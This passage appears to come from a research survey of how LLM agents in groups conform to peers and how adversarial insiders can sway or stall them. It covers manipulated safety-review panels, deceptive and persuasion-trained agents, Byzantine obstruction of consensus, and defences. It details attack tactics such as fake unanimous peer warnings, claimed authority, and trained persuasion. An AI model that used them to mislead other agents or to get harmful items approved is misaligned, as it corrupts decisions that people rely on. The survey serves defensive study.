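One or two adversaries usually did little harm, but three, a majority, did a lot. On questions about gender that the text does not answer, where the correct response is "unknown", GPT-4o scored 96.3% with two adversaries, 82.7% with three and 16.7% with five. Gemma3 12B fell from 95.6% to zero. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 97.5% to 21.5%, so its ability to reason at length gave it little protection.

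More capable adversaries lowered scores more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro against three adversarial copies of itself, and 22.6% when the larger Qwen2.5-14B played the adversaries. The 14B model scored higher against 7B adversaries than against copies of itself. GPT-4o often lowered the Qwen models' scores less than Qwen2.5-14B did, which suggests that arguments from a model's own family are more likely to sway it.

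A single adversary could gain influence by writing more. When its argument grew from about 53 words to about 254, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on gender questions whose answers were in the text fell from 81.4% to 71.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by less than two points. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone persuades.

Rhetorical style had mixed effects. Claims of expertise and appeals to logic lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores on MMLU-Pro, but no style lowered the 7B model's scores further. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who merely sounded certain were less persuasive than peers who stated an answer plainly, while peers who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive than those who stated it plainly.

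Ko's results probably overstate how far an agent would abandon its own view in an ordinary discussion. The representative had instructions to combine all agents' perspectives and choose an answer based on their responses, without explaining its choice. It also had no earlier answer of its own to defend. When all five peers give the same answer, choosing it is close to following those instructions. In a separate case, the researchers did ask for an explanation. Although the text described a man throwing a bottle at a bartender, the agent answered that nobody could tell who had started the fight, and mentioned that most of the responses said so.

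### A panel of safety reviewers

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, applied the Asch design to safety decisions. Six open models from five families reviewed content from six datasets of harmful and benign material. Each reviewer judged an item alone, then judged it again after receiving one inserted message. In the main condition, the message listed six named peers who all gave the wrong label, in phrases such as "My current choice is A". In the control condition, six peers appeared but abstained. The peers were only text, so the reviewers never saw one another's real votes. The researchers combined the six verdicts by flagging an item as unsafe if at least four reviewers voted to flag it.

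One benign item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six reviewers called it safe when judging alone and unsafe after reading the message.

| | Benign items flagged by an average reviewer | Benign items flagged by the panel | Harmful items missed by an average reviewer | Harmful items missed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | – | – |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
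| Six peers give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 22.1% | 7.7% |

Abstaining peers alone raised the average reviewer's false alarms by 20 points. On three of the datasets, they raised the severity that Gemma-2-9B assigned to benign items from 0.6 to 7.6 out of 10. The model may have treated the second question, or the silence, as a hint that something was wrong. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed a rise of 51 points to the peers' opinion, which added only 31 points to the effect of abstaining peers.

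Even a minority of wrong peers could change reviewers' verdicts. In a test on four of the reviewers, the share of safe verdicts that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points when one of the six peers was wrong, and reached 96% when all six were. The effect also extended beyond borderline items. Reviewers flipped their verdicts on 85.7% of the benign items they had given a severity of zero, compared with 65.0% of those they had scored higher. This seems to contradict the finding that models resist far-fetched answers, but the reviewers here were older and mostly small models. They also use the severity scale differently, so the gap between the two rates may partly reflect which models give zeros.

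### Why voting made it worse

A majority vote corrects mistakes that only a few members make, but the message caused nearly all the reviewers to make the same mistake. Reviewers differed widely around the average error rate of 87.5%. Four of the six changed almost every safe verdict to unsafe when the message instructed them to, and OLMo-2-7B already flagged nearly everything when the peers were silent. Qwen2.5-32B followed such a message in only 10.5% of cases. The other five reviewers exceeded the four votes needed, so they outvoted the panel's most reliable member every time. If all six reviewers had erred independently 87.5% of the time, the panel would have flagged about 97% of benign items, so the voting rule would account for most of the rise above the average even without the differences between reviewers.

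The same rule also protected the panel against missing harmful items. The panel lets a harmful item through only if at least three reviewers call it safe, and only Qwen2.5-7B readily did so when peers told it to. The average reviewer's misses nearly tripled, but the panel's hardly changed.

To measure this asymmetry, Hu and Qu took each verdict that a reviewer gave when its peers were silent and showed the reviewer a message asserting the opposite. Reviewers switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and from "unsafe" to "safe" 16.8% of the time. The gap depends heavily on which models are on the panel. Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B never switched to "safe", and because they flagged so much already, they supplied 44% of the initial "unsafe" verdicts and under 1% of the initial "safe" ones. Leaving them out raises the rate of switching to "safe" to about 30% and leaves the rate of switching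 to "unsafe" at 75%. Among the remaining four models, only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B showed a large gap. The prompt also listed "unsafe" as option A, so a preference for the first letter may have contributed.

One could defend the asymmetry as prudence. If missing a threat is twenty times as bad as raising a false alarm, a reviewer should flag anything with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful, and six warnings might well raise its estimate above that threshold. But a filter is useful only if it lets some things through, and an attacker who can insert a few false warnings could make this panel flag practically everything, including questions about cooking. Its verdicts would then contain no information, and the people who depend on them would have to check every item themselves or switch the panel off.

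The asymmetry is also weak protection against an attacker who wants something harmful approved. Hu and Qu replaced the six peers with one supposed senior reviewer who declared a harmful item safe. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B 75.8%, and Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B about a third each, while the other two models never changed their verdicts. If these changes were independent, at least three of the six reviewers would approve about 44% of the harmful items that all six had judged correctly, and the panel would miss those items. This estimate is rough because real changes are probably correlated, but it shows that a claim of authority can get harmful items approved when pressure from six ordinary peers mostly cannot.

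Newer models were not consistently more resistant to the wrong message. After receiving it, GPT-4o-mini changed between 78% and 95% of its correct safe verdicts, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1-mini changed between 8% and 20%, and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12% and 58%. Each figure comes from about 40 items, too few to show a trend across generations. The experiment also used a single message, so it did not test what would happen if the reviewers could question their peers.

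### When deferring to peers is rational

An agent that changes its mind because others disagree is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ on a question with two options, and $k$ independent, honest peers, each right with probability $q$, all choose the other option. The odds that the agent is right are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{k}.$$

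With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the agent should keep its answer when two peers disagree, because it still has a 62% chance of being right, and give it up when three disagree, because its chance falls to 41%. If six disagree, its chance is only 5%. But an agent that was 99.9% sure at the start should keep its answer even against six such peers, because it still has an 86% chance of being right. A reviewer that understands a question about gutting fish should be this sure.

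The calculation holds only if the peers' errors are independent. If the peers are copies of one model that always err together, six opinions count as one, and the agent that was 90% sure is still right 79% of the time. Similarly, group members who have read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistakes.

Whether the peers are honest matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all six are colluding to promote the wrong answer. Colluding peers would always be unanimously wrong, which honest peers rarely are, so collusion becomes a good explanation for the disagreement. This raises the chance that the agent is right from 5% back to about 90%. An agent that sees even a modest risk of collusion should therefore give unanimity much less weight than one that assumes good faith.

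Models in these experiments are rarely told how reliable, independent or honest their peers are. A wrong answer in an Asch-type test therefore shows that the model is vulnerable to peer influence, but not that it updated irrationally given what it knew.

### How a test can separate pressure from evidence

Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from *normative* conformity, in which they want acceptance or want to avoid conflict. Researchers can test for normative conformity by changing something that has no bearing on the right answer, such as whether a ballot is secret. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told six models that people in a meeting were voting on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit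 and said that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. Four of the models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but conformed much more when told that its vote would affect its performance evaluation. Most of the models Bellina tested also conformed more when told that others would see their answers, even though one answer was clearly correct.

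These results are hard to explain as reasonable updating. They do not show that a model feels pressure, however, since it may be reproducing how people behave in such situations. They also suggest that having agents vote secretly would remove some conformity without withholding any evidence.

A second kind of test checks what happens when the peers are right. An agent that never changes its mind would look perfect in an experiment with only wrong peers, yet it would be useless in a discussion. BenchForm, the benchmark that Weng and colleagues built from 3,299 reasoning questions, includes both cases. A model answers alone, and then again after six peers have all given a wrong answer ($W$) or all given the correct one ($C$). The two main rates are

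$$CR^{W} = \frac{\text{right alone, wrong after } W}{\text{right alone}}, \qquad CR^{C} = \frac{\text{wrong alone, right after } C}{\text{wrong alone}}.$$

Qwen2-7B accepted 98.7% of corrections ($CR^{C}$) and gave up 95.3% of its correct answers ($CR^{W}$), so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Llama3.1-405B accepted 29.0% of corrections and gave up 10.0% of its correct answers. We would expect a gap like this if the model were updating reasonably. The model could produce it without judging any arguments, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and may simply give way when unsure, which is also reasonable.

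BenchForm also varies the peers' record. In the Trust protocol, the peers answer several questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. Five large models abandoned 31.3% of their correct answers, compared with 23.5% when the peers had no record. Trusting someone with a good record is sensible, but a patient adversary could exploit that trust by being helpful first. In the Doubt protocol, the peers start with wrong answers and finish with a correct one. The models then got wrong 47.2% of the final questions they had answered correctly alone, even though all their peers gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but rejecting a correct answer from a discredited source is closer to the opposite. In principle, a misaligned participant with a bad record could turn others against the safe option by endorsing it.

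Asking a model why it changed its answer is a poor substitute for such tests. In cases where BenchForm showed that peers had changed a model's answer, Llama3-70B reported their influence in 160 of 254 and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. In one of the Llama3-70B cases, the model reasoned correctly to the right answer and then chose the wrong one.

In free debates, peers give arguments along with their answers, so it is harder to tell whether an agent was persuaded or merely conformed. Wynn and colleagues counted how agents changed their answers and found more changes from correct to incorrect than the reverse. The count alone is weak evidence that debate does harm, because agents that are right 75% of the time would abandon three right answers for every wrong one even if they were equally likely to abandon right and wrong answers. The groups' final accuracy is better evidence. On MMLU, a group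 of one Llama and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% after debate, while a group with one agent each from GPT, Llama and Mistral rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer agreed with them. The researchers then told the agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff, to discourage agreement for its own sake. Harmful changes of answer did not fall significantly and in many cases increased. This may be because the agents were already trying to be correct and could not tell which arguments were sound.

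Hussain and Nielbo's results support this explanation. They measured *Resistance*, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and *Receptivity*, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. They tried five prompts meant to make models more independent, and each one that significantly improved Resistance reduced Receptivity. Those prompts made models less likely to change their answers, but no better at judging when they should. For example, a prompt that asked models to reflect on their answers raised Resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points.

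Asking a model to work through the question before answering worked better than the other prompts on the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. It raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6, because the model could compare the peers' answer with its own derivation. On hard science questions and isolated facts, where the models' derivations were unreliable, it had the same trade-off as the other prompts. Safety judgements include both kinds of question. An agent can often work out whether a command would delete a database, but it may have no way to check a peer's claim that the owner has already approved the deletion.

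## How one insider changes a group's decision through argument

In a group of four, an insider has one vote and cannot outvote the other three members. But all three read its argument, and a member that accepts the argument will defend the insider's answer to the rest in its own words. The remaining members can then receive the same reasoning from what look like separate sources.

### What an argument adds to a vote

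Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured which part of a message changes its reader's answer. They took debates between three copies of one model, picked cases where an agent disagreed with a peer, and showed the agent either the peer's final answer alone or the peer's reasoning with the final line removed. If the agent had answered $X$ and the peer $Y$, its leaning towards the peer is

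$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

For Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's bare answer raised $m$ by 0.59, multiplying the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by about 1.8. The reasoning raised $m$ by 1.31, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the combined effect, and 72% on safety questions. These shares probably overstate what the argument itself adds, because a reader can usually tell from the reasoning which answer the peer chose.

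*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models adopted the same wrong answer when a peer presented it with different kinds of support. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer only stated it and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible argument. The rates were 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead, so ordinary debates would produce lower rates. They also tested text that looked like reasoning but didn't address the question. Compared with a plain assertion that the answer was correct, this filler made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely. Only an argument about the question itself misled all three models more often than the filler did.

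Agents often seem to change their minds before they have written any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues interrupted Qwen agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately. In debates, 65.4% already gave the answer they would later write, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. A persuaded agent's explanation is therefore often a defence of a choice it has already made. The next reader may mistake this explanation for an independent check.

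### One wrong claim in three rounds

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript that shows how one member can change a group's decision through argument. Two aligned agents and an adversary, all copies of GPT-3.5, debate why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The right answer is A, that standard functions do not check the length of strings. The adversary has instructions to argue for B, that there is no storage check in external memory. A hypothetical version of this debate adds a third aligned agent that also starts with A.

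In round 1, the members answer privately. The three aligned agents choose A, the right answer, and the insider argues for B, so an immediate vote would go three to one for A.

In round 2, each aligned agent reads two arguments for A and one for B. The first aligned agent in the transcript switches to B because it considers B "a more encompassing answer". It has received no new information about memory, but it now compares the answers by breadth instead of truth. The second agent keeps A, and the third presumably does too.

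In round 3, the second agent reads two arguments for B, one from an agent that used to support A, and the third agent's argument for A. In the transcript, the second agent had no ally left and also switched to B, after "balancing the specific versus general causes". If it switches here too, B still wins even though the third agent holds out for A, by three votes to one, or two to one if only the aligned agents' votes count.

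Excluding the insider after round 2 would come too late, since the first agent is now arguing for the insider's answer. That agent is also unlikely to switch back. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the model's own earlier answer, without changing the text, the model's odds of choosing that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on which model they tested. An agent that has switched sees an argument for the wrong answer under its own name in every later round. Consistent with this, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back when Amayuelas and colleagues extended debates to as many as nine rounds.

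### The first demonstration and its successors

In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues gave an early demonstration that one adversary could sway a group through argument across many questions. They ran three-member groups on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, using five models in turn. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the accuracy of aligned GPT-3.5 agents fell from 61.6% in the first round to 52.7% in the second and 33.5% in the third. These figures exclude the adversary, whose vote would lower the group's score even if it persuaded nobody. Over the same rounds, the average share of the other members who agreed with the adversary rose from 32.5% to 60.0%.

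GPT-4o held up much better. The accuracy of its aligned agents fell from 85.0% to 83.5% on MMLU, and the group's majority answer improved over the rounds on the misconceptions test. But the adversary was another copy of GPT-4o, and it often failed to follow its instructions to defend a wrong answer. It gave the right answer to 33% of the MMLU questions in the first round and 16% in the third. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have resisted an adversary that consistently defended wrong answers.

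Larger groups scored higher overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. A warning that some agents might be trying to mislead the others helped most models, but not all. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings. In its experiments, a single adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds or giving simple warnings did not reliably prevent this. Letting the adversary retrieve documents could also make a flawed argument more credible, even when the documents were poor.

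### A deceptive member in a layered group

One deceptive member can do even more damage when the agent making the decision cannot check the facts. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a layered group of seven agents. Three agents write responses, three more read these and write their own, and the last agent reads only the second set of responses before it answers. In a reading test, they gave the first six agents a story and the correct answer to a question about it, and told them to argue for the answer without stating it. The last agent never saw the story. When an agent in the second layer was deceptive, it received a wrong answer instead, and argued for it and against the correct one.

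When the first six agents could each read the whole story and the final agent was Llama-3.1-70B, the deceiver lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. When each could read only part of the story and the final agent was Mixtral-8x22B, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral scored 37.9% when given only the question. Splitting the story may not explain the whole difference between the two tests, because the final model also changed and the deceiver in the second test ignored what the first layer had written. Missing text explains little of the fall to 44.3%, since accuracy rose by 45 points when Wolf and colleagues removed the deceiver's message, and with it that agent's part of the story.

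Reading honest arguments also seems to have made deceivers worse at arguing for the wrong answer. With Llama as the last agent, the group was only 23.2% accurate when three deceivers were in the first layer, but 64.2% accurate when three were in the second. The deceivers in the second layer were closer to the decision, but they had read honest responses first. A model trained to deceive might not have this weakness.

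One deceptive agent also cut the group's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what Llama-3.1-70B achieves alone (38.1%). This benchmark compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. Wolf and colleagues undid much of the damage by sorting the agents' messages into two clusters by similarity and discarding the smaller one. On the reading test with the split story, this raised accuracy from 44% to 82%. But the filter could also discard the message of an honest agent that was the only one to notice a problem.

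### An insider trained to persuade

The adversaries in these studies relied mostly on instructions, but Ju and colleagues trained an insider to persuade. It debated three aligned agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, one of which was prompted to be suggestible. After three rounds, the aligned agents chose the answer by majority vote, so the insider's vote didn't count.

An insider trained to persuade lowered the aligned agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 69% to 25%. The strongest earlier attack, which also used a model trained to persuade, lowered it to 43%. An untrained model in the insider's place lowered it to 61%, so most of the damage came from skill at persuasion. The insider was a smaller model than the agents it misled, so a group is not necessarily safe when its members are more capable than the insider.

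Voting gave the group no protection. If three agents were each right 25.4% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 16% of the time. The group's actual accuracy was 25.6%, almost the same as a single agent's, because the members tended to be right or wrong together. They did so even without the insider. Independent agents with 68.9% accuracy would reach about 77% by voting, but the group reached only 69.1%. Debate had apparently removed the independence that makes voting useful. Batra and colleagues found the same in honest groups running on Qwen3.5-9B and two other models. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents that had debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters.

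Ju and colleagues also tested a game in which three aligned agents had up to ten rounds to converge on the same number between 0 and 20. There was no vote and no correct number. The aligned agents reached consensus in 46% of games without an insider and in 14% with one. Persuasion can therefore prevent agreement as well as lead a group to a wrong answer.

How far these results generalise is uncertain. The insider did about as much harm on four other question sets, but in the number game it did not work against agents running on Gemma-3-12B. The aligned agents in each group were copies of one model, and the researchers did not test groups of different models or decisions by a judge.

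### Training agents to resist

The simplest defence is to make agents harder to persuade, but Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* why this can backfire. They generated conversations in which two models argued about trivia questions, and used them to train some models only to resist wrong answers, some only to accept right ones, and some to do both. They tested each model on conversations in which a partner pushed it from a right answer to a wrong one or the other way round.

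| Llama-3.1-70B | Ends correct when pushed from right to wrong | Ends correct when pushed from wrong to right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained to do both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist made it nearly impossible to correct. This training also didn't help the model keep its right answers on this test, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. The balanced training improved both abilities. It also made a team of this model and a weaker one less dependent on which model spoke first.

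The balanced models seem to have learned to compare the two answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to its partner's were alone enough to predict, in about 96% of cases, whether it would switch. How confident the partner sounded made no significant difference. Comparing answers is sensible for trivia, where a model can often recognise a right answer it failed to produce, but it would help less when the model finds the insider's claim as plausible as the truth.

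Ju and colleagues trained the aligned agents on debates that the insider had attacked. The trained agents scored 71% without an insider and 69% with one, so the training largely removed the insider's effect. The training also protected them from the strongest earlier attack, under which they scored 68%. But the researchers did not retrain the insider against these agents, as a real attacker might.

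It is unclear how much this training reduced the agents' openness to other views. It rewarded an agent for giving the answer it had given in the same debate without the insider, even if that answer was wrong, so an agent could in principle learn to ignore anyone who disagrees with it. The slightly higher score without an insider is reassuring, but agents that start with good answers can score well without listening to anyone. A better test would put one correct agent among three trained agents that are all wrong and count how often it persuades them.

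If insiders are rare, even a small loss of accuracy in honest debates could outweigh the benefit of the training. The training raised accuracy by about 43 points in attacked debates. If it lowered accuracy by two points in honest ones, it would improve average accuracy only if insiders were present in more than about 4% of debates. The training might still be worthwhile for a group that makes dangerous decisions, even if insiders are rarer than that, because one successful attack could do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

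Instructions to be independent can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the fifth of agents they judged most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were already right, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy among those most at risk by 14.6 points. The prompt therefore works well when we know which agents are right, but a group with that information would have little need to debate.

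Warnings about particular information may have a smaller downside. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in three-member groups a false passage as background, without asking any agent to deceive. When all three agents had read the passage, adding a one-sentence warning that such information might be unreliable raised accuracy under majority voting by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. The benefit was smaller and less consistent with only one misinformed agent, and no agent in these groups was trying to overcome the warning.

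### From wrong answers to unsafe choices

Most of these experiments use questions with factual answers, so they show directly that arguments can corrupt an agent's judgement, but only indirectly that arguments can change its stance on safety. The findings are most relevant to safety when an unsafe choice rests on a factual mistake, as when an insider convinces a reviewer that a command deletes only temporary files when it deletes a customer's records. But an insider might also persuade an agent that a risk it fully understands is worth taking, and accuracy on exam questions is a poor measure of how easily that happens.

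An agent's safety stance could be harder to change than its answer to an exam question, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. It could also be easier to change, because an agent can check a calculation but often has no comparable way to check a moral argument. Batra and colleagues found that reasoning supplies 72% of a message's influence on safety questions, but that doesn't show which is true, because the figure measures the argument's share of the influence and not how strong the influence is.

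Becker and colleagues asked groups of three agents whether everyday actions were morally wrong. When one agent had read a false passage, groups that debated before voting were 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than groups with the same information that voted without talking. This held for all three models tested. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it disagreed with the others more often and so had more chances to change their minds.

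Arguments can spread true information in the same way. On a common-sense test in the same study, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused only 25–28% of the loss from giving it to all three. True information had an advantage on this test, which gives some support to the hope that debate favours the truth. In both tests, though, the agents that went wrong had been misinformed or had believed a misinformed peer, and no agent argued for a harmful choice.

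## Reaching agreement when some members obstruct it

A misaligned member that cannot persuade the group may still be able to stop it from deciding. Obstruction takes less skill than persuasion, since the member only has to keep the aligned members from agreeing until time runs out and doesn't have to argue convincingly for any particular answer. Computer scientists studied this problem decades before language models existed.

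### The Byzantine generals

The term *Byzantine* comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around a city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. In the core version, a commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. A solution must make all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Traitors may do anything, including telling different generals different things.

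Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, and a traitorous Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

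A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outvote him. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same three reports and reach the same result. In general, $n$ members can tolerate $f$ traitors only if

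$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

The bound applies when a traitor can misreport what others said. If members sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem can be solved with any number of traitors. Many deliberating groups resemble the signed case, because software copies each message to every member under its author's name.

The theory also assumes that traitors cannot change a loyal general's mind, since each loyal general forms an opinion and then follows a fixed procedure. Lamport and colleagues argue that a majority vote then protects the army from a bad plan, because a few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This argument fails for language models because an insider can create the split by persuasion, and aligned agents may be split even when one option is dangerous.

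### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of property they want from such a procedure. A *safety* property means that some bad thing never happens, and a *liveness* property means that some good thing eventually happens (Alpern and Schneider, 1985, *Defining Liveness*). For a group that must agree, safety means that the aligned members never settle on a wrong or inconsistent result, and liveness means that they eventually settle.

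Safety in this technical sense is not the same as safety in AI safety research. A group can unanimously approve deleting a hospital's records and still be technically safe, if "wrong" only means a value that no aligned member proposed. A group that never decides anything is also technically safe, because it never reaches a wrong agreement. Whether its indecision is safe in the ordinary sense depends on what happens to the records in the meantime.

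### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number with a short public explanation, sees what the others proposed, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement is valid if all aligned agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has a reason to prefer one number to another, so the game tests only coordination.

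Only 41.6% of the 600 runs with no adversary ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

A warning about adversaries also lowered the rate of valid agreement when there were none. Groups of the 14B model reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with a prompt that said the network might contain Byzantine agents, and they took about twice as long with the warning. The paper describes the first prompt as leaving out any mention of adversaries, but the prompt assures the agents that everyone is honest and tells them to trust each other. The 16-point gap therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and the effect might be smaller if the warning were compared with a prompt that did neither. Even so, the warnings that helped most models resist a persuasive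 adversary in earlier experiments may make agreement slower or less likely in groups that need to converge.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight aligned agents running on the 14B model, with 25 runs for each number. A single Byzantine agent made valid agreement much rarer. Nearly all the additional failures were timeouts, and groups seldom stopped without a valid agreement.

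The Byzantine agents were instructed to keep the aligned agents from agreeing, and they won if time ran out, so they had no reason to pull the group towards a number of their own. The results therefore don't show whether these groups were hard to steer. When Ju and colleagues trained an insider to promote a wrong answer, the aligned agents often adopted it.

The agents did not use an easy solution to the game, which is for each to adopt the median proposal. They all see the same proposals, so they would then hold the same number after one round. With eight aligned and four Byzantine agents, the sixth-lowest of the twelve numbers always lies within the range of the aligned agents' numbers. (That number might not be one an aligned agent started with, so the rule would need adjusting to meet Berdoz's definition of validity.) The failures therefore come from how these models behave when asked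 to converge, not from any mathematical limit.

### How much of the stalling comes from the rule

Stopping requires votes from two thirds of *all* agents, which makes obstruction easier because an obstructive agent counts towards the total and can withhold its vote. If Byzantine agents never vote to stop, the eight aligned agents must supply all the required votes.

| Byzantine agents added | Votes needed to stop | Aligned agents that can hold out without blocking |
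|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 0 |

With three or four Byzantine agents, every aligned agent has a veto over ending the game. Suppose the aligned agents already hold the same number, but each is unsure whether the stray proposals come from honest peers and votes to stop only half the time. If six of the eight votes are enough, the game has a 14% chance of ending each round and will almost certainly end within 50. If all eight are necessary, the chance is 0.4% per round and about 18% over 50 rounds. These figures assume that the agents hesitate independently, but real agents that remember earlier rounds might grow more or less willing to stop.

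The rule cannot explain the effect of the first Byzantine agent, since the group needs six aligned votes with or without that agent. The instructions may explain some of it. The prompt that warned of adversaries also told aligned agents that *all* agents must propose the same number to win, although elsewhere it required this only of honest agents. An agent that followed the first statement would wait for an adversary that was not trying to agree.

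Lowering the threshold would make blocking harder, but it would also make it easier for the Byzantine agents to win by ending the game too early. With twelve agents and a threshold of eight, four Byzantine agents can end the game early if four aligned agents vote too soon. With a threshold of seven, they need only three.

A similar experiment without a stopping vote shows that the rule is only part of the problem. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), 15 aligned agents running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a number from 0 to 50 within a fixed number of rounds. Without adversaries, they succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. With six Byzantine agents added, they failed in all 30 runs, even though a group of 21 can tolerate six under the classical bound. The bound guarantees only that some procedure would work, and these agents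 were making up their own as they went.

### When one of four agents obstructs

GPT-4o agents were much better at converging. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same 0-to-20 number game as Ju and colleagues. They prompted the three aligned agents to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and the fourth was either neutral or an insider secretly instructed to prevent agreement.

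The aligned agents agreed in 95% of runs without the insider and 86% with it, averaged over ten mixes of personalities. An insider trained for the task lowered the rate only slightly further, to 83%. Each average covers 500 runs, so the nine-point drop is too large to be chance.

In two mixes, agreement was more frequent with the prompted insider. With one agent of each personality, the rate rose from 96% to 98%, a difference of one run in 50. With two stubborn agents and a neutral one, it rose from 82% to 92% (41 runs to 46). The standard error of that difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so a ten-point gap could easily arise by chance, especially with ten mixes to compare. The 82% was also unusually low, since no other mix fell below 90% without the insider. Fifty runs are enough to detect a large effect, such as the fall from 96% to 72% among three suggestible agents, but not to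 establish that an insider ever helps a group agree.

The pattern is clearer when the mixes are grouped by whether they include a stubborn agent. In the four mixes without one, an insider reduced average agreement from 99% to 79%. In the six mixes with at least one, agreement fell only from 93% to 91%. A stubborn aligned agent may give the others a fixed position to converge on, which makes the insider's movements matter less. The exception was groups of one stubborn and two suggestible agents, where agreement fell from 96% to 80%. The pattern also comes from regrouping published results, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. If it holds, a stubborn agent slightly lowers agreement in honest groups but prevents a much larger loss in attacked ones, at least when any shared position is acceptable.

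### Discarding extreme values

A group can limit what an obstructive member does without knowing which member it is. The best-known method is the Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. It assumes that each aligned member has at most $F$ misbehaving neighbours. In every round, each member

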